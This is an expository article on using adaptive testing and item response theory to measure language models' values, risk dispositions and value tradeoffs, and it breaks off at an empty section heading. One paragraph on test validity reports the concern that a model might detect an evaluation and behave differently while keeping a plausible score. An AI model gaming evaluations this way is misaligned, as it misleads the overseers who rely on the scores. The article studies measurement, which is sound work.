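# Adaptive item selection for measuring an AI model's values and dispositions

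## Adaptive tests, and what it means to test a model's values

Computerized adaptive testing (CAT) is a testing method in which a computer chooses each question based on the answers to earlier ones. A candidate who answers correctly usually gets a harder question next, and one who answers wrongly gets an easier one, so nobody spends long on questions far above or below their level. The GMAT, an admission test for business schools, works this way. The method developed in ability testing, but psychologists have also used it to measure mood and personality, where no answer is correct. More recently, researchers have applied it to language models, at first to measure what the models know and, in 2026, how safely they behave. A further step would be to measure a model's values, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice and how much of one good it gives up to get some of another. How far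 the method can be used for this is still mostly an open question.

The practical motive for adaptive testing is to ask fewer questions. Most safety tests for language models make every model answer the whole of a fixed list. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts covering 314 categories of risk, and that SafetyBench has 11,435 multiple-choice questions. Running a full modern suite takes on the order of 100,000 responses. Values tests are no smaller. The dataset behind *Value Alignment Tax* (2026), a study of 56 values, has 29,568 scenes. Much of this effort is wasted because nearly all models pass, or nearly all fail, many of the questions, and those questions do little to distinguish one model from another.

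Adaptive exams for people can be about as reliable as paper exams with far fewer questions. *A Method for Severely Constrained Item Selection in Adaptive Testing* (Stocking and Swanson, 1993) simulated a 27-question adaptive verbal exam and found it as reliable as the average 85-question paper exam it was meant to replace (0.91 on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent scores). A 25-question adaptive mathematics exam reached 0.92, compared with 0.93 for a 60-question paper version.

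A psychiatric example is closer to measuring values. *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss, 2011) describes a mood and anxiety questionnaire of 626 yes/no questions that Weiss and his colleagues shortened by 95 percent for its overall score. On the mood scale alone, an average of 27 of the 161 questions separated patients with bipolar disorder from those without it by 1.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.63 when all 161 were scored conventionally. This was one study of about 150 people, but it suggests that a short test with well-chosen questions can distinguish groups better than a long one.

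There are early signs that adaptive selection can similarly reduce the number of prompts needed to test language models. On AIR-Bench, Spagliardi and colleagues used six adaptively chosen prompts to rank models in nearly the same order as the full 5,694 did (a rank correlation of 0.91), though the reduction varied widely across benchmarks.

### Items, traits and the response curve

An item is a test question or scenario together with the rule for scoring the answer. A request for a fake doctor's note is therefore one item if the scorer looks for a refusal and a different item if the scorer looks for good prose. An item bank is the set of items a test draws from, with an estimate of each item's properties. Psychometricians, who specialize in mental measurement, estimate these properties before using the items to measure anyone, and they call this step calibration.

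The test estimates a latent trait, written θ (theta), which testers can't observe directly and must infer from answers. The trait may be mathematical ability, but Weiss also uses the word "trait" for attitudes and personality, and a model's tendency to refuse dubious requests fits this broad usage. The scale has no natural zero, so by convention 0 is usually the average of the group that supplied the calibration data, and one unit is that group's standard deviation.

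Item response theory (IRT) is the family of statistical formulas, or response models, that connect θ to answers. The one that recurs most often in work on language models is the two-parameter logistic curve, or 2PL:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that the respondent gives the keyed answer, the one scored as 1. In an exam, that is the correct answer. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the curve to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. There, the keyed answer is the one each benchmark rewards, usually a refusal of a harmful request.

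The item's location, b, is the value of θ at which the two answers are equally likely. Ability testers call it difficulty. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the probability changes as θ passes b.

Suppose the fake doctor's note has b = 0.5 and a = 1.5, with refusal as the keyed answer. A model at θ = −1, rather more compliant than average, refuses about 10 percent of the time. A model at θ = 0.5 refuses half the time, and a strict model at θ = 2 refuses about 90 percent of the time. If a were 0.5 instead, with b unchanged, the compliant model would refuse 32 percent of the time and the strict one 68 percent, so a single answer would be much weaker evidence for telling them apart.

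Because θ and b lie on one scale, two models can receive comparable estimates even if they answered quite different items. Adaptive tests depend on this, because they steer each respondent towards items near their own level, and nearly everyone ends up giving the keyed answer about half the time. The raw percentage is therefore of almost no use for comparing respondents, who differ instead in which items they split evenly on.

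### The adaptive loop

Weiss traces adaptive testing to the intelligence test that the French psychologist Alfred Binet introduced in 1905. Binet assigned each question to the age at which about half of children could answer it, which is close to the modern definition of location. In Weiss's imaginary example, an examiner believes an eight-year-old is bright and so starts with questions for nine-year-olds. The examiner then moves down through the age levels until the child gets every question at one level right, and up until the child gets every question at one level wrong. The child answers 60 of the 210 questions in the bank, and the rest would have added little information.

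Binet's test needed a trained psychologist for every child, and cheap paper exams displaced it from about 1918. Stocking and Swanson date the revival of adaptive testing to 1951, when William Turnbull proposed "tailored testing". Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the American test publisher Educational Testing Service, worked out much of the theory between 1952 and 1980, and David Weiss developed adaptive tests on computers from the early 1970s. Spagliardi and colleagues cite a 1984 paper by Weiss and G. Gage Kingsbury for the procedure they run on language models. Large admission exams had adopted adaptive testing by the 1990s, according to *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

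In outline, the procedure has five steps:

1. Start from a provisional θ. This is usually the average, unless the tester knows something about the respondent. A bad guess costs little, because the later answers correct it.
2. Choose the unused item that should narrow the estimate most at the current θ. The usual yardstick is Fisher information, which is highest for sharp items located near that θ.
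3. Ask the item and score the answer at once. With a language model, the scorer is often a second language model acting as judge.
4. Update θ using all the answers so far, and work out the standard error, the likely size of the mistake in the estimate.
5. Stop if the standard error has fallen below a preset limit or the test has reached its maximum length. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Weiss prints the record of one such test. The provisional θ was −0.24. The estimate rose to 1.13 after ten items, with a standard error of 0.56, and to 1.55 after forty, with a standard error of 0.22. The test ended there because forty items was the maximum, although the target standard error was 0.20. Most of the change in the estimate came in the first ten items, and the other thirty mainly reduced the standard error.

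### Capability, propensity, value and tradeoff

None of this depends on what θ stands for, which is convenient but a little risky, since the same method will produce a number for almost anything. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the interchangeable use of words like "capability", "propensity" and "values", and offers a way to tell capabilities from propensities.

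On their account, a capability shows in how behaviour changes as the task becomes more demanding. They give the example of a language model that may add short numbers without fail but start making mistakes as the numbers get longer and require more carrying.

A propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do, and it shows in how the model's behaviour changes with the incentives in a situation. Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, but apologises and agrees when the user insists on Sydney. The model can answer correctly, so the error comes from its tendency to give way. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes item banks for such dispositions, including items that test whether a model drops a correct answer under social pressure.

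Safety benchmarks do not always separate what a model knows from what it tends to do. One of the six that Spagliardi and colleagues analyse is a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge relevant to weapons, and it counts a correct answer as unsafe. A model with a poor safety score on this test may simply know a lot of biology. The test does not measure the model's propensity to help someone build a weapon.

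A value is harder to define, but for testing it is probably enough to treat it as a consideration that a model's choices favour across many kinds of situation. If a model reports the bad reviews along with the good ones, admits its own mistake in a spreadsheet and tells a student that their proof has a gap, honesty is a reasonable name for what those choices have in common. Any one of these choices alone would show only a propensity in one setting.

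A value tradeoff is how much of one value a model gives up to gain some of another. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) study what a speaker says when a friend who has baked a bad cake asks how it tasted. They told language models what the speaker thought of the cake, on a scale of one to five stars, and had them pick the speaker's reply from eight phrases. From these choices they estimated how much weight each model put on conveying the truth, on sparing the friend's feelings, and on being seen to care about one or the other. When the prompt told a model to be informative or to be kind, the weights moved in the expected direction, and more sharply than they do in people given the same instruction. So a model's choice of words can reveal something about the relative weights it gives to values, at least in a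 setting this simple. The study used a fixed set of scenes rather than an adaptive test.

Many studies of conflicting values use a simpler measure, such as the winning rate in *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026). This is the share of everyday dilemmas involving two given values in which the model prefers one to the other. If a model prefers honesty to kindness in 70 percent of cases, the rate shows which it usually chooses, but not how much the truth must hurt before it chooses kindness. The model might abandon honesty as soon as the truth would hurt a little, or only when it would be cruel, and either habit could produce a rate of 70 percent on a suitable mix of dilemmas.

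To measure how the model trades one value against the other, a tester has to vary the stakes. The friend might be about to eat the cake alone, serve it to guests, or stake her savings on a bakery. At some point in such a series, the model may become as likely to tell the truth as to soften it. This indifference point clearly resembles the location b of an item, which is the main reason to think that adaptive testing might suit tradeoffs.

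How much of one value a model would give up for another matters because developers already try to set this trade-off. As Che and Wu (2026) note in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, the written constitutions that developers give their models specify how to trade off helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty when they conflict. But the adaptive tests of 2026 mostly measured refusal, excessive refusal and truthfulness. A model's θ for refusing harmful requests is its propensity to refuse them, and it does not show how much helpfulness the model would sacrifice to avoid a given harm.

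### Where a values test departs from an exam

Unlike an exam, a test of values may have no right answers, and a higher level of the trait may not be better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) includes a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless model takes the 1 percent chance and a timid one takes the certain $10, so both do worse than a model in between. A curve that only rises with θ cannot describe this, and the paper instead uses one with an ideal band in the middle. This choice still has a best answer on average, but the bad cake question may have none, in which case the keyed answer marks only a direction, towards candour or towards tact.

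Calibration also needs many respondents, and few models are available. Stocking and Swanson's item bank rested on samples of more than 2,000 candidates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis, the largest of its kind for safety benchmarks, covers 192 models, 36 of them from one developer, Alibaba. Small samples make the estimates of a and b unreliable. Voudouris and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that when θ comes from comparing systems with each other, adding stronger models or dropping weaker ones changes every model's measurement, although no model has changed its behaviour. They take this as evidence that such a θ is not really a property of the model. The objection also applies to IRT on capability tests, but it is more serious where there is no independent standard of a correct answer.

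Exam boards keep their questions secret, but many benchmark items are public and can end up in training data. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a worse model may then outrank a better one because it was better prepared. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn of another problem, that a model which detects an evaluation could change its behaviour selectively and still keep a plausible overall score. This would violate an assumption that Zhuang and colleagues list as basic to adaptive testing, that θ stays constant throughout the test. If a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, the adaptive procedure may settle on the θ for that behaviour, and the standard error will be just as small as if it had found the θ for the model's behaviour outside tests.

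## Response curves for dispositions that have no right answer

On the 2PL curve, a higher θ always makes the keyed answer more likely. This suits ability, since a student who gets better at algebra does not start getting easy equations wrong. It suits many dispositions badly, including appetite for risk and willingness to commit to an answer. An assistant that talks at length about things it knows nothing about is about as unhelpful as one that never commits to an answer.

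The shape of the response curve depends on the scoring rule as well as the disposition. Suppose an item offers a gamble. If the keyed answer is to take the gamble, the probability of that answer rises steadily with the model's appetite for risk, and the 2PL is suitable. If the keyed answer is the better option, models with very low or very high appetites for risk both choose badly, and the probability of a keyed answer peaks somewhere in between. Testers who want to know whether a disposition leads to bad decisions have to score how good the decisions are, so they need a curve with a peak.

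### Ideal points

Psychologists who measure attitudes ran into this problem decades ago, with statements such as "I think capital punishment is necessary but I wish it were not". Someone firmly opposed to capital punishment will disagree, and so will someone enthusiastic about it. Only people with mixed feelings will agree. The probability of agreeing therefore peaks where the respondent's θ, which this literature calls the ideal point, matches the statement's location. In *The application of an unfolding model of the PIRT type*, Andrich (1988) proposed a model in which this probability depends on the squared distance between θ and that location. He fitted it to statements about capital punishment, and their estimated locations agreed with those from an older scaling method.

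These are also called unfolding models, because "disagree" combines two opposite reasons for disagreeing, and the analyst has to separate, or unfold, them. Andrich's *Hyperbolic Cosine Latent Trait Models for Unfolding Direct Responses and Pairwise Preferences* (1995) splits "disagree" into disagreeing from below the statement's location and disagreeing from above it. Besides its location, each statement also gets a number that sets how wide a range of people will tend to agree with it.

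The most popular model of this family is probably the generalized graded unfolding model, or GGUM, which handles answers on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin (1998), in *The Generalized Graded Unfolding Model*, found in simulations that it needs about 750 respondents for accurate item estimates, and about 20 items with six answer categories to place each person. They published the model in a journal in *A General Item Response Theory Model for Unfolding Unidimensional Polytomous Responses* (2000). Needing so many respondents makes the model difficult to use on language models, since the largest safety analysis so far had 192 respondents.

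Using the wrong curve can rank people badly. Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, analysed the answers of 2,621 Americans to ten questions about immigration. One question proposed letting undocumented immigrants stay if they learned English and paid a significant fine. Conservatives may object to letting them stay and liberals to the conditions, so people at both ends disagree. A model whose response curves have no peaks fitted the survey much worse than two unfolding models did. Its ranking of people seemed unrelated to their party, while both unfolding models largely separated Democrats from Republicans.

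### The bilogistic curve

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues brought this idea to language models. Each of their items has a demand interval, running from a lower bound l to an upper bound u, within which a model is likely to choose well. In one item the model must replace a broken-down car and can have a red one that does 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that does 14.9 or a yellow one that does 21.2. On a scale where positive values mean a liking for red and negative values a liking for blue, the interval is −2 to 2. A mild bias either way leaves the yellow car as the choice, while a very strong one does not. (A language model read these bounds off each item with the help of a written rubric, so nobody had to estimate them from answers.)

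Write σ(x) for the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The probability of success is then

P = A · σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ))

The first σ is an ordinary 2PL curve that rises as θ passes the lower bound. The second is its mirror image and falls as θ passes the upper bound, so their product is high only between the bounds.

The terms A and a′ repair a defect in the plain product. With A = 1, a′ = 1 and an interval from 0 to 1, the curve never gets above 0.39, so even an ideally placed model would fail most of the time. This makes little sense. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot $101, only a narrow range of colour preferences leads to the right choice, but a model inside that range should choose correctly just as reliably as it would if the blue pot held $200. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore set, with r for half the width of the interval,

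a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

The formula for a′ makes both sides of the curve steeper as the interval narrows, and A rescales the curve so that it reaches exactly 1 in the middle. The probability at the bounds stays close to a half (between 0.50 and 0.57 at any width when a = 1), so each bound has roughly the same meaning as b in the 2PL.

The 2PL is the special case in which the upper bound goes to infinity. Then r grows without limit, a′ shrinks to a, and both A and the falling σ approach 1, which leaves σ(a(θ − l)), the ordinary curve with b = l. Ability items fit this case because more of the trait never lowers the probability of a correct response.

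Describing an item only by the midpoint of its interval would leave out the interval's width. A task that demands perfect neutrality and a task to which the disposition is irrelevant both have a midpoint of 0, but the first interval has zero width and the second is infinite.

Two features of the formula look questionable. First, it uses one value of a for both sides, so the curve is symmetric and treats a model that is slightly too timid the same as one that is slightly too reckless. The GGUM has the same constraint, and Lei and Rodriguez found that it fitted their survey less well than a model that allowed asymmetric curves. Second, the formula makes the curve steeper for narrow intervals by convention, and nobody estimated this effect from data. This matters for adaptive testing, as the information figures below show.

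### Steering twelve models

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to shift the behaviour of twelve language models, to see whether the estimates responded to real changes. They tested four scales: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of pronouncing on matters outside one's knowledge. The 1,412 multiple-choice questions were all easy enough that ability should not decide the answer. Each model answered once without a system prompt, to measure its default, and again under each of seven prompts graded from −3 to +3. On the risk scale, for example, the +2 prompt told the model to take the safe option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value. For each condition, the researchers estimated θ as the value that made the observed successes and failures most probable.

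Their measure of steerability is the correlation r between the level a prompt asked for and the θ they then estimated. It was at least 0.9 for 37 of the 48 combinations of model and scale, and eight of the eleven exceptions were on the extraversion scale. The estimates at each level are more revealing than the correlations:

| Model and scale | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
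| Llama 3.3, extraversion | −2.56 | −1.84 | −0.90 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 2.23 | 2.31 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, extraversion | 1.44 | −1.94 | −0.92 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 2.20 | 2.30 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, risk aversion | −1.35 | 3.64 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 | 1.40 | 3.63 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2, ultracrepidarianism | −1.64 | −1.56 | −0.81 | −0.61 | −0.58 | −0.21 | −0.18 | 0.95 |

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe GPT-4o as resisting the extraversion prompts, but this is probably a mistake. Six of its seven estimates are almost the same as Llama 3.3's. The exception, 1.44, has a standard error of 1.96, and the fitted curve explained none of the variation in the answers. Without that estimate, the correlation is 0.99. Gemma 3 shows the same pattern on this scale, and its correlation rises from 0.62 to 0.95. Estimation failed even more plainly for OpenAI's o1 at −3 on ultracrepidarianism, where θ was −13.68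 with a standard error of 393.

The Qwen model is a harder case. When prompted to show a strong preference for risk, it scored 3.64, beyond the cautious end of the scale, with a standard error of only 0.26. Similarly, Nemotron-Cascade-14B, an NVIDIA model, scored 2.74 on extraversion when prompted to be extremely introverted, with a standard error of 0.14. Its steerability on that scale was 0.12, the lowest in the experiment. These models may have misread their prompts, but the shape of the curve suggests another explanation, discussed below.

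Llama 3.2's estimates on the ultracrepidarianism scale moved in the right direction at every step, but they stayed on the cautious side of zero even when the model was prompted to be incautious. The correlation was still high because it reflects the order of the estimates, which makes it a poor measure of how far the model moved.

Without a prompt, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 leaned towards red, at 1.11 and 1.28, while Llama 3.3 was almost neutral at −0.02. Some of the more striking defaults are less reliable. Llama 3.2 had a default of −2.79 on the risk scale, close to the most reckless end, but scored only −0.27 under a prompt that asked for an unconditional preference for the biggest possible gain. The model seems unlikely to be more reckless by default than when told to be reckless. o1's apparent lean towards introversion, −0.94, is also uncertain because its standard error is 1.96.

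The experiment shows that θ usually tracks deliberate changes in a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about a model's default behaviour, which a test of values is meant to measure. A prompt that spells out when to choose the safe option nearly dictates the answers, and an unprompted model has no known true level to compare the estimate with.

### Where an interval item is informative

For an item with two outcomes, Fisher information is the slope of the curve squared, divided by P(1 − P). On an ordinary 2PL item it peaks at the item's location, but an interval item behaves differently. These are the values for an interval from −3 to 3 with a = 1, and they are the same on the negative side:

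| θ | Probability of success | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The item gives nearly five times as much information about a model at the edge of the interval as about one in the middle. Even the 0.11 in the middle is an overstatement, because it depends on the curve reaching exactly 1. If a well-placed model gave the other response 1 percent of the time for some unrelated reason, the information at the centre would be zero, since a small change in θ hardly changes the response probability near the curve's peak. Andrich (1988) found the same two-humped pattern for attitude statements. A selection rule should therefore look for items with an edge near the current θ. A rule that matched θ to the middle of the interval would pick some of the least useful items in the bank.

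The convention for narrow intervals is a problem for adaptive testing. For an interval from 0 to 1, the formula raises the steepness a from 1 to 7.4, and the information at the edge is about 15, roughly thirty times that of the wider item. An adaptive test would favor such items, although their apparent precision comes from the formula and not from any model's answers. Test builders should estimate the steepness from data first, or at least cap it.

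### Which side is the model on?

A wrong answer to a two-sided item does not show whether the model has too much or too little of the disposition. Suppose a model succeeds on an item with the interval −3 to 3 and fails one with the interval −1 to 1, with a = 1 for both. The likelihood, which is the probability of these two answers for each possible θ, has equal peaks near −1.9 and 1.9. Averaging the peaks gives 0, where the likelihood is lower than at either peak.

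This happens with real data. In the immigration survey, 8.1 percent of respondents had estimates with more than one peak under Lei and Rodriguez's model, and 61 percent did under the GGUM, whose symmetric curves carry less information about direction. These respondents often lacked strong views on the two clearly partisan questions. Lei and Rodriguez advise against short questionnaires made up mostly of items with a peak, and their warning applies to adaptive tests because these are short by design.

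The same ambiguity might explain why the Qwen and Nemotron models ended up at the wrong end of the scale. A model that fails nearly every item fits either extreme about equally well, and the estimation procedure may have picked the wrong one. The small standard errors are not evidence against this, because the usual standard error measures how sharp one peak is and is unaffected by a second peak elsewhere.

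One-sided items resolve the ambiguity. In the example above, a success on a 2PL item with a = 1 and b = 0 makes the upper peak 6.7 times as probable as the lower one. But the usual selection rule might not pick such an item. If the current estimate is θ = 1.9, the bilogistic formula gives an information of 0.84 for an item with the interval −1.9 to 1.9, while a one-sided item with a = 1 has at most 0.25. The rule would therefore pick the interval item, which cannot distinguish 1.9 from −1.9. A selection rule for these items should take into account every plausible value of θ, at least until the sign is clear.

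A simpler remedy is to write one-sided items. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released 8,376 items for 28 propensities, including ten values from a standard list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They designed every item to detect bias in only one direction, so its intended interval always extends to one end of the scale. An item labelled −2 to +3 should flag only models below −2. If an analyst treats the outer bound as infinite, each item reduces to a rising or falling 2PL curve, leaving little need for the bilogistic model.

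Testers could also record which option a model chooses, which takes no extra effort. In the car question, a model that wrongly picks the red car and a model that picks the blue car are on opposite sides of the interval. Scoring both choices as 0 discards which side each model is on, and that is the information the likelihood lacks. A person who ticks "disagree" doesn't reveal their side, but a language model that chooses among three options does.

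### A single tradeoff as a scale

A tradeoff between two values may not need an interval. If the tester records only whether the model accepts each offer, and the rate of exchange offered steadily improves, the probability of accepting should rise from near 0 to near 1, crossing one half at the indifference point.

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, measured such points for six models. Each model played an assistant deciding whether its user should accept an inconvenience for money, such as a longer wait for an appointment. The researchers held the inconvenience fixed and varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 logarithmic steps. They ran the experiment five times, fitted a logistic curve to the answers, and took the payment with a 50 percent chance of acceptance as the model's price. For an hour's wait, the price ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash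 to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For pain at half the user's tolerance, it was about €1 for Llama 3.3 and about €149 for GPT-4o.

This was not an adaptive test, but it is easy to recast as one. Treat each offer as an item, make declining it the keyed answer, and set the item's location b to the logarithm of the payment. Then

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

and θ is the logarithm of the model's price. A model with a higher θ holds out for more money. GPT-4o's price of €5.32 for an hour's wait corresponds to θ = 0.73 in base-10 logarithms.

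An advantage over most of IRT is that the tester chooses b when writing the item instead of estimating it from the answers of hundreds of models. Because the scale is in euros, adding a stronger model to the comparison does not change the other models' θ. This largely answers the objection of Voudouris and colleagues that a θ derived from comparing models is not really a property of any of them. The advantage is smaller when neither value comes in units. In the bad cake example, a tester can put the stakes in order, from eating it alone to opening a bakery, but would still need data to say how far apart they are.

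Adaptive selection could also require many fewer questions. If a model's answers switch cleanly from no to yes at some payment, seven offers are enough to locate the switch to within about 7 percent, with each offer halving the remaining range on the logarithmic scale. Cedro and colleagues report mostly sharp boundaries, so a clean switch is a plausible assumption.

The calculation assumes that the probability of acceptance rises steadily with the payment and that there is a single threshold to find. Cedro and colleagues state the first assumption, but their own data include exceptions to it. Some models tended to reject round payments of €10, €100 and €1,000 while accepting others nearby, most noticeably DeepSeek-V3 in the waiting scenario. A halving search between €0.10 and €1,000 begins at €10. If DeepSeek-V3 refused that and then €100, the search would end up just above €100, although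 the model's fitted price is €1.82. Offering €9 or €11 instead would avoid this error, but such exceptions are a good reason to test a few offers far from the current estimate.

Most of the models also turned down money with no inconvenience attached in at least one scenario. When asked why, they often said the offer looked suspicious. This suspicion could in principle make very generous payments less acceptable than moderate ones. Acceptance would then rise and later fall as the payment grew, so a tradeoff would need an interval after all.

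The idea of a single threshold is even more doubtful. GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait had a standard deviation of €0.30 from resampling the answers. But when Cedro and colleagues varied the wording, the price fell to €2.49 for a request in the first person and rose to €10.88 for one in Dutch. Mixtral's ranged from €0.55, when it reasoned before answering, to about €32, when the appointment was with a doctor. Some of these differences may be sensible, since a doctor's appointment can matter more than an unspecified one, but the difference in Dutch is harder to justify. Either way, θ here applies to a model under a particular wording, so a usable test would have to sample wordings and report the spread.

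A price for one quantity also does not establish a general rate of exchange. Llama 3.3 required about €1 to wait an hour, but about the same sum was enough for waits of up to five hours. Its hourly rate fell by a factor of about five as the wait grew, which a tester who asked only about one hour would have missed.

Asking for the indifference point directly would be quicker still. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asks how much the price of one of two offers would have to change before the user had no preference between them. It also asks separately for the most the user would pay for each item. The two sets of answers should be consistent with each other, but they are not. A stated indifference point is therefore a doubtful substitute for one inferred from choices.

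### Models that refuse to trade

Some models refuse every trade they are offered. Mixtral declined every payment for pain, up to €1,000. The 2PL cannot represent this, because its curve assumes that a large enough payment always brings the probability of declining close to zero. When every response is a refusal, the likelihood keeps rising as θ increases, so θ has no maximum-likelihood estimate. An adaptive test would keep offering larger payments until it ran out of items. A prior distribution would keep the estimate finite, but the estimate would mostly reflect the prior and the largest payment in the item bank.

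Cedro and colleagues sensibly give Mixtral's price for accepting pain as "more than €1,000". But their average across the four scenarios counts it as exactly €1,000, which gives Mixtral the highest average of the six models, €253, even though its other three prices were all below €8. Mixtral is better described as willing to wait or walk for fairly little money but unwilling to accept pain for €1,000. The average instead makes it look as if Mixtral values comfort very highly.

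A refusal can also mean different things, which a yes/no item cannot distinguish. The model's price may be above the range offered, in which case it would accept a large enough offer. It may treat the good as not for sale, as many people would treat a friend's secret. Or it may be declining to take part in the exercise.

Letting the model decline to choose helps separate indifference from rejection of the tradeoff. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reran a set of moral dilemmas with two extra answers, "equal" and "depends". It excluded both when ranking the model's values and reported how often they occurred as a separate figure. For a single tradeoff, it would be better to treat the two answers differently. "Equal" suggests that the offer is close to the indifference point, so it is useful evidence about θ. "Depends" may mean that the model does not accept the terms of the trade, in which case it provides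 no evidence about θ.

Experiments can show whether leaving out such answers distorts the remaining ones. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a neutral option to tests of social bias. Models varied widely in how often they chose it, but when they did take a side, their preferences were close to those they had shown under forced choice. If that also holds for tradeoffs, a tester could fit the curve to the offers a model is willing to judge, but would need to publish the refusal rate alongside θ, because two models with the same θ could refuse at very different rates.

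## Estimating item properties when few models can be tested

When one side of a tradeoff is money, the tester sets the item's location by choosing the payment. For most items, the tester has to estimate the location from models' answers. Nobody can tell just by reading a request for a fake doctor's note, for example, that a model at θ = 0.5 will refuse it half the time. The tester may have only a few dozen models for this calibration, or at best a few hundred.

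### Estimating models and items together

Calibration looks circular because placing an item on the scale requires the θ of each model that answered it, and those θs have to be estimated from the same answers. One solution, called joint maximum likelihood, is to find the θs and item properties that together make the observed answers most probable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an analysis of a knowledge benchmark, avoids this method because of a flaw that statisticians identified in 1948. Each extra model adds another unknown θ, so the item estimates may not converge to their true values, however many models take the test.

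The usual remedy is marginal maximum likelihood, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use. It leaves the individual θs until last. The analyst assumes that they follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and averages over that curve. The probability of one model's whole set of answers is then

∫ [ ∏ Pⱼ(θ)^xⱼ · (1 − Pⱼ(θ))^(1 − xⱼ) ] φ(θ) dθ

Here xⱼ is 1 if the model gave the keyed answer to item j and 0 otherwise, Pⱼ is the item's response curve, and φ is the bell curve. The product runs over all the items. The analyst looks for the values of a and b for every item that make all the models' answers most probable.

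Software typically does this in rounds. It starts with rough guesses for the curves and works out how probable each value of θ is for each model, given its answers. It then refits every item's curve using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the curves stop changing. Only then does it estimate each model's θ, with the curves held fixed. (Variational methods, which replace the exact calculation with a simpler approximation, are an alternative for large datasets, and GETA, a values test that writes new items as it runs, uses one.)

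The bell curve also sets the scale's zero point. The answers alone cannot do this because adding the same number to every θ and every b does not change the predicted probabilities (Land and Bikel, 2026, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*).

### Items that look better than they are

Suppose every model above θ = 0.4 refuses a certain request and every model below it complies. The nearest models on either side are at 0.3 and 0.5. With b = 0.4 and a = 10, the curve gives each a 73 percent chance of doing what it did. With a = 50, the chance is over 99 percent. A steeper curve always fits better, so the likelihood has no maximum and the estimate of a grows without limit. In a sample of thousands, some model near the boundary would almost certainly break the pattern and keep the estimate finite, but in a sample of 50, a fairly ordinary item may split the models perfectly by chance.

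Özdemir (2026), in *Estimability before accuracy*, simulated item calibration with groups about the size of a school class. The tests had 20 items with true discriminations between 1 and 2. With 40 respondents, more than half of the calibrations failed outright, and in those that succeeded the largest estimated discrimination averaged 5.77. With 200 respondents, nearly all succeeded, and the largest estimate averaged 2.64. Where calibration succeeded, the respondents' scores were hardly affected, and estimated θ correlated with true θ at 0.91 with 40 respondents and 0.92 with 200. Everyone answered all 20 items, so the other items probably limited the harm from those with exaggerated discriminations.

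The number of models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' safety data is near the upper end of this range, but the data cover far more items. The researchers collected one answer from each available model to each of 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests. The other three test refusal of harmless requests, health questions whose harm depends on context, and truthfulness. The researchers dropped items that had no valid answers or on which every model scored the same, which left 5,067.

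To check the discriminations, they split the models at random into two halves and calibrated the items separately in each. On average over ten splits, the 25 items with the highest discrimination (a) in the first half kept only 28 percent of it in the second half on AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench, two of the benchmarks of harmful requests. An item's peak information grows with the square of a, so an item that keeps 28 percent of its a keeps about 8 percent of its apparent information.

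Priors help a lot. A prior on a penalizes extreme values, so the fitted curve is very steep only when the evidence for it is strong. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put one prior on the discriminations and another on the items' intercepts (−ab in the 2PL), which also keeps the location estimates from diverging to infinity. The retained discrimination rose to 68 percent on AdvBench and 76 percent on HarmBench, but the items that look best still have only about half their apparent information. Each half contained fewer than 100 models, so a calibration on the full set should be somewhat more reliable.

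A more drastic remedy is to give every item the same discrimination, a, as in the one-parameter or 1PL model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reject this because the fitted discriminations vary about tenfold within every benchmark. The 1PL nevertheless scores better than the 2PL on seven of the eight benchmarks under BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters heavily, while the 2PL scores better on all eight under AIC, which penalises them less. They attribute the BIC result to the size of its penalty, which may be right, but their split-half check suggests that some of the tenfold variation is noise. A tester with only a few dozen models would probably do better with a common a.

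### Why adaptive selection makes the error worse

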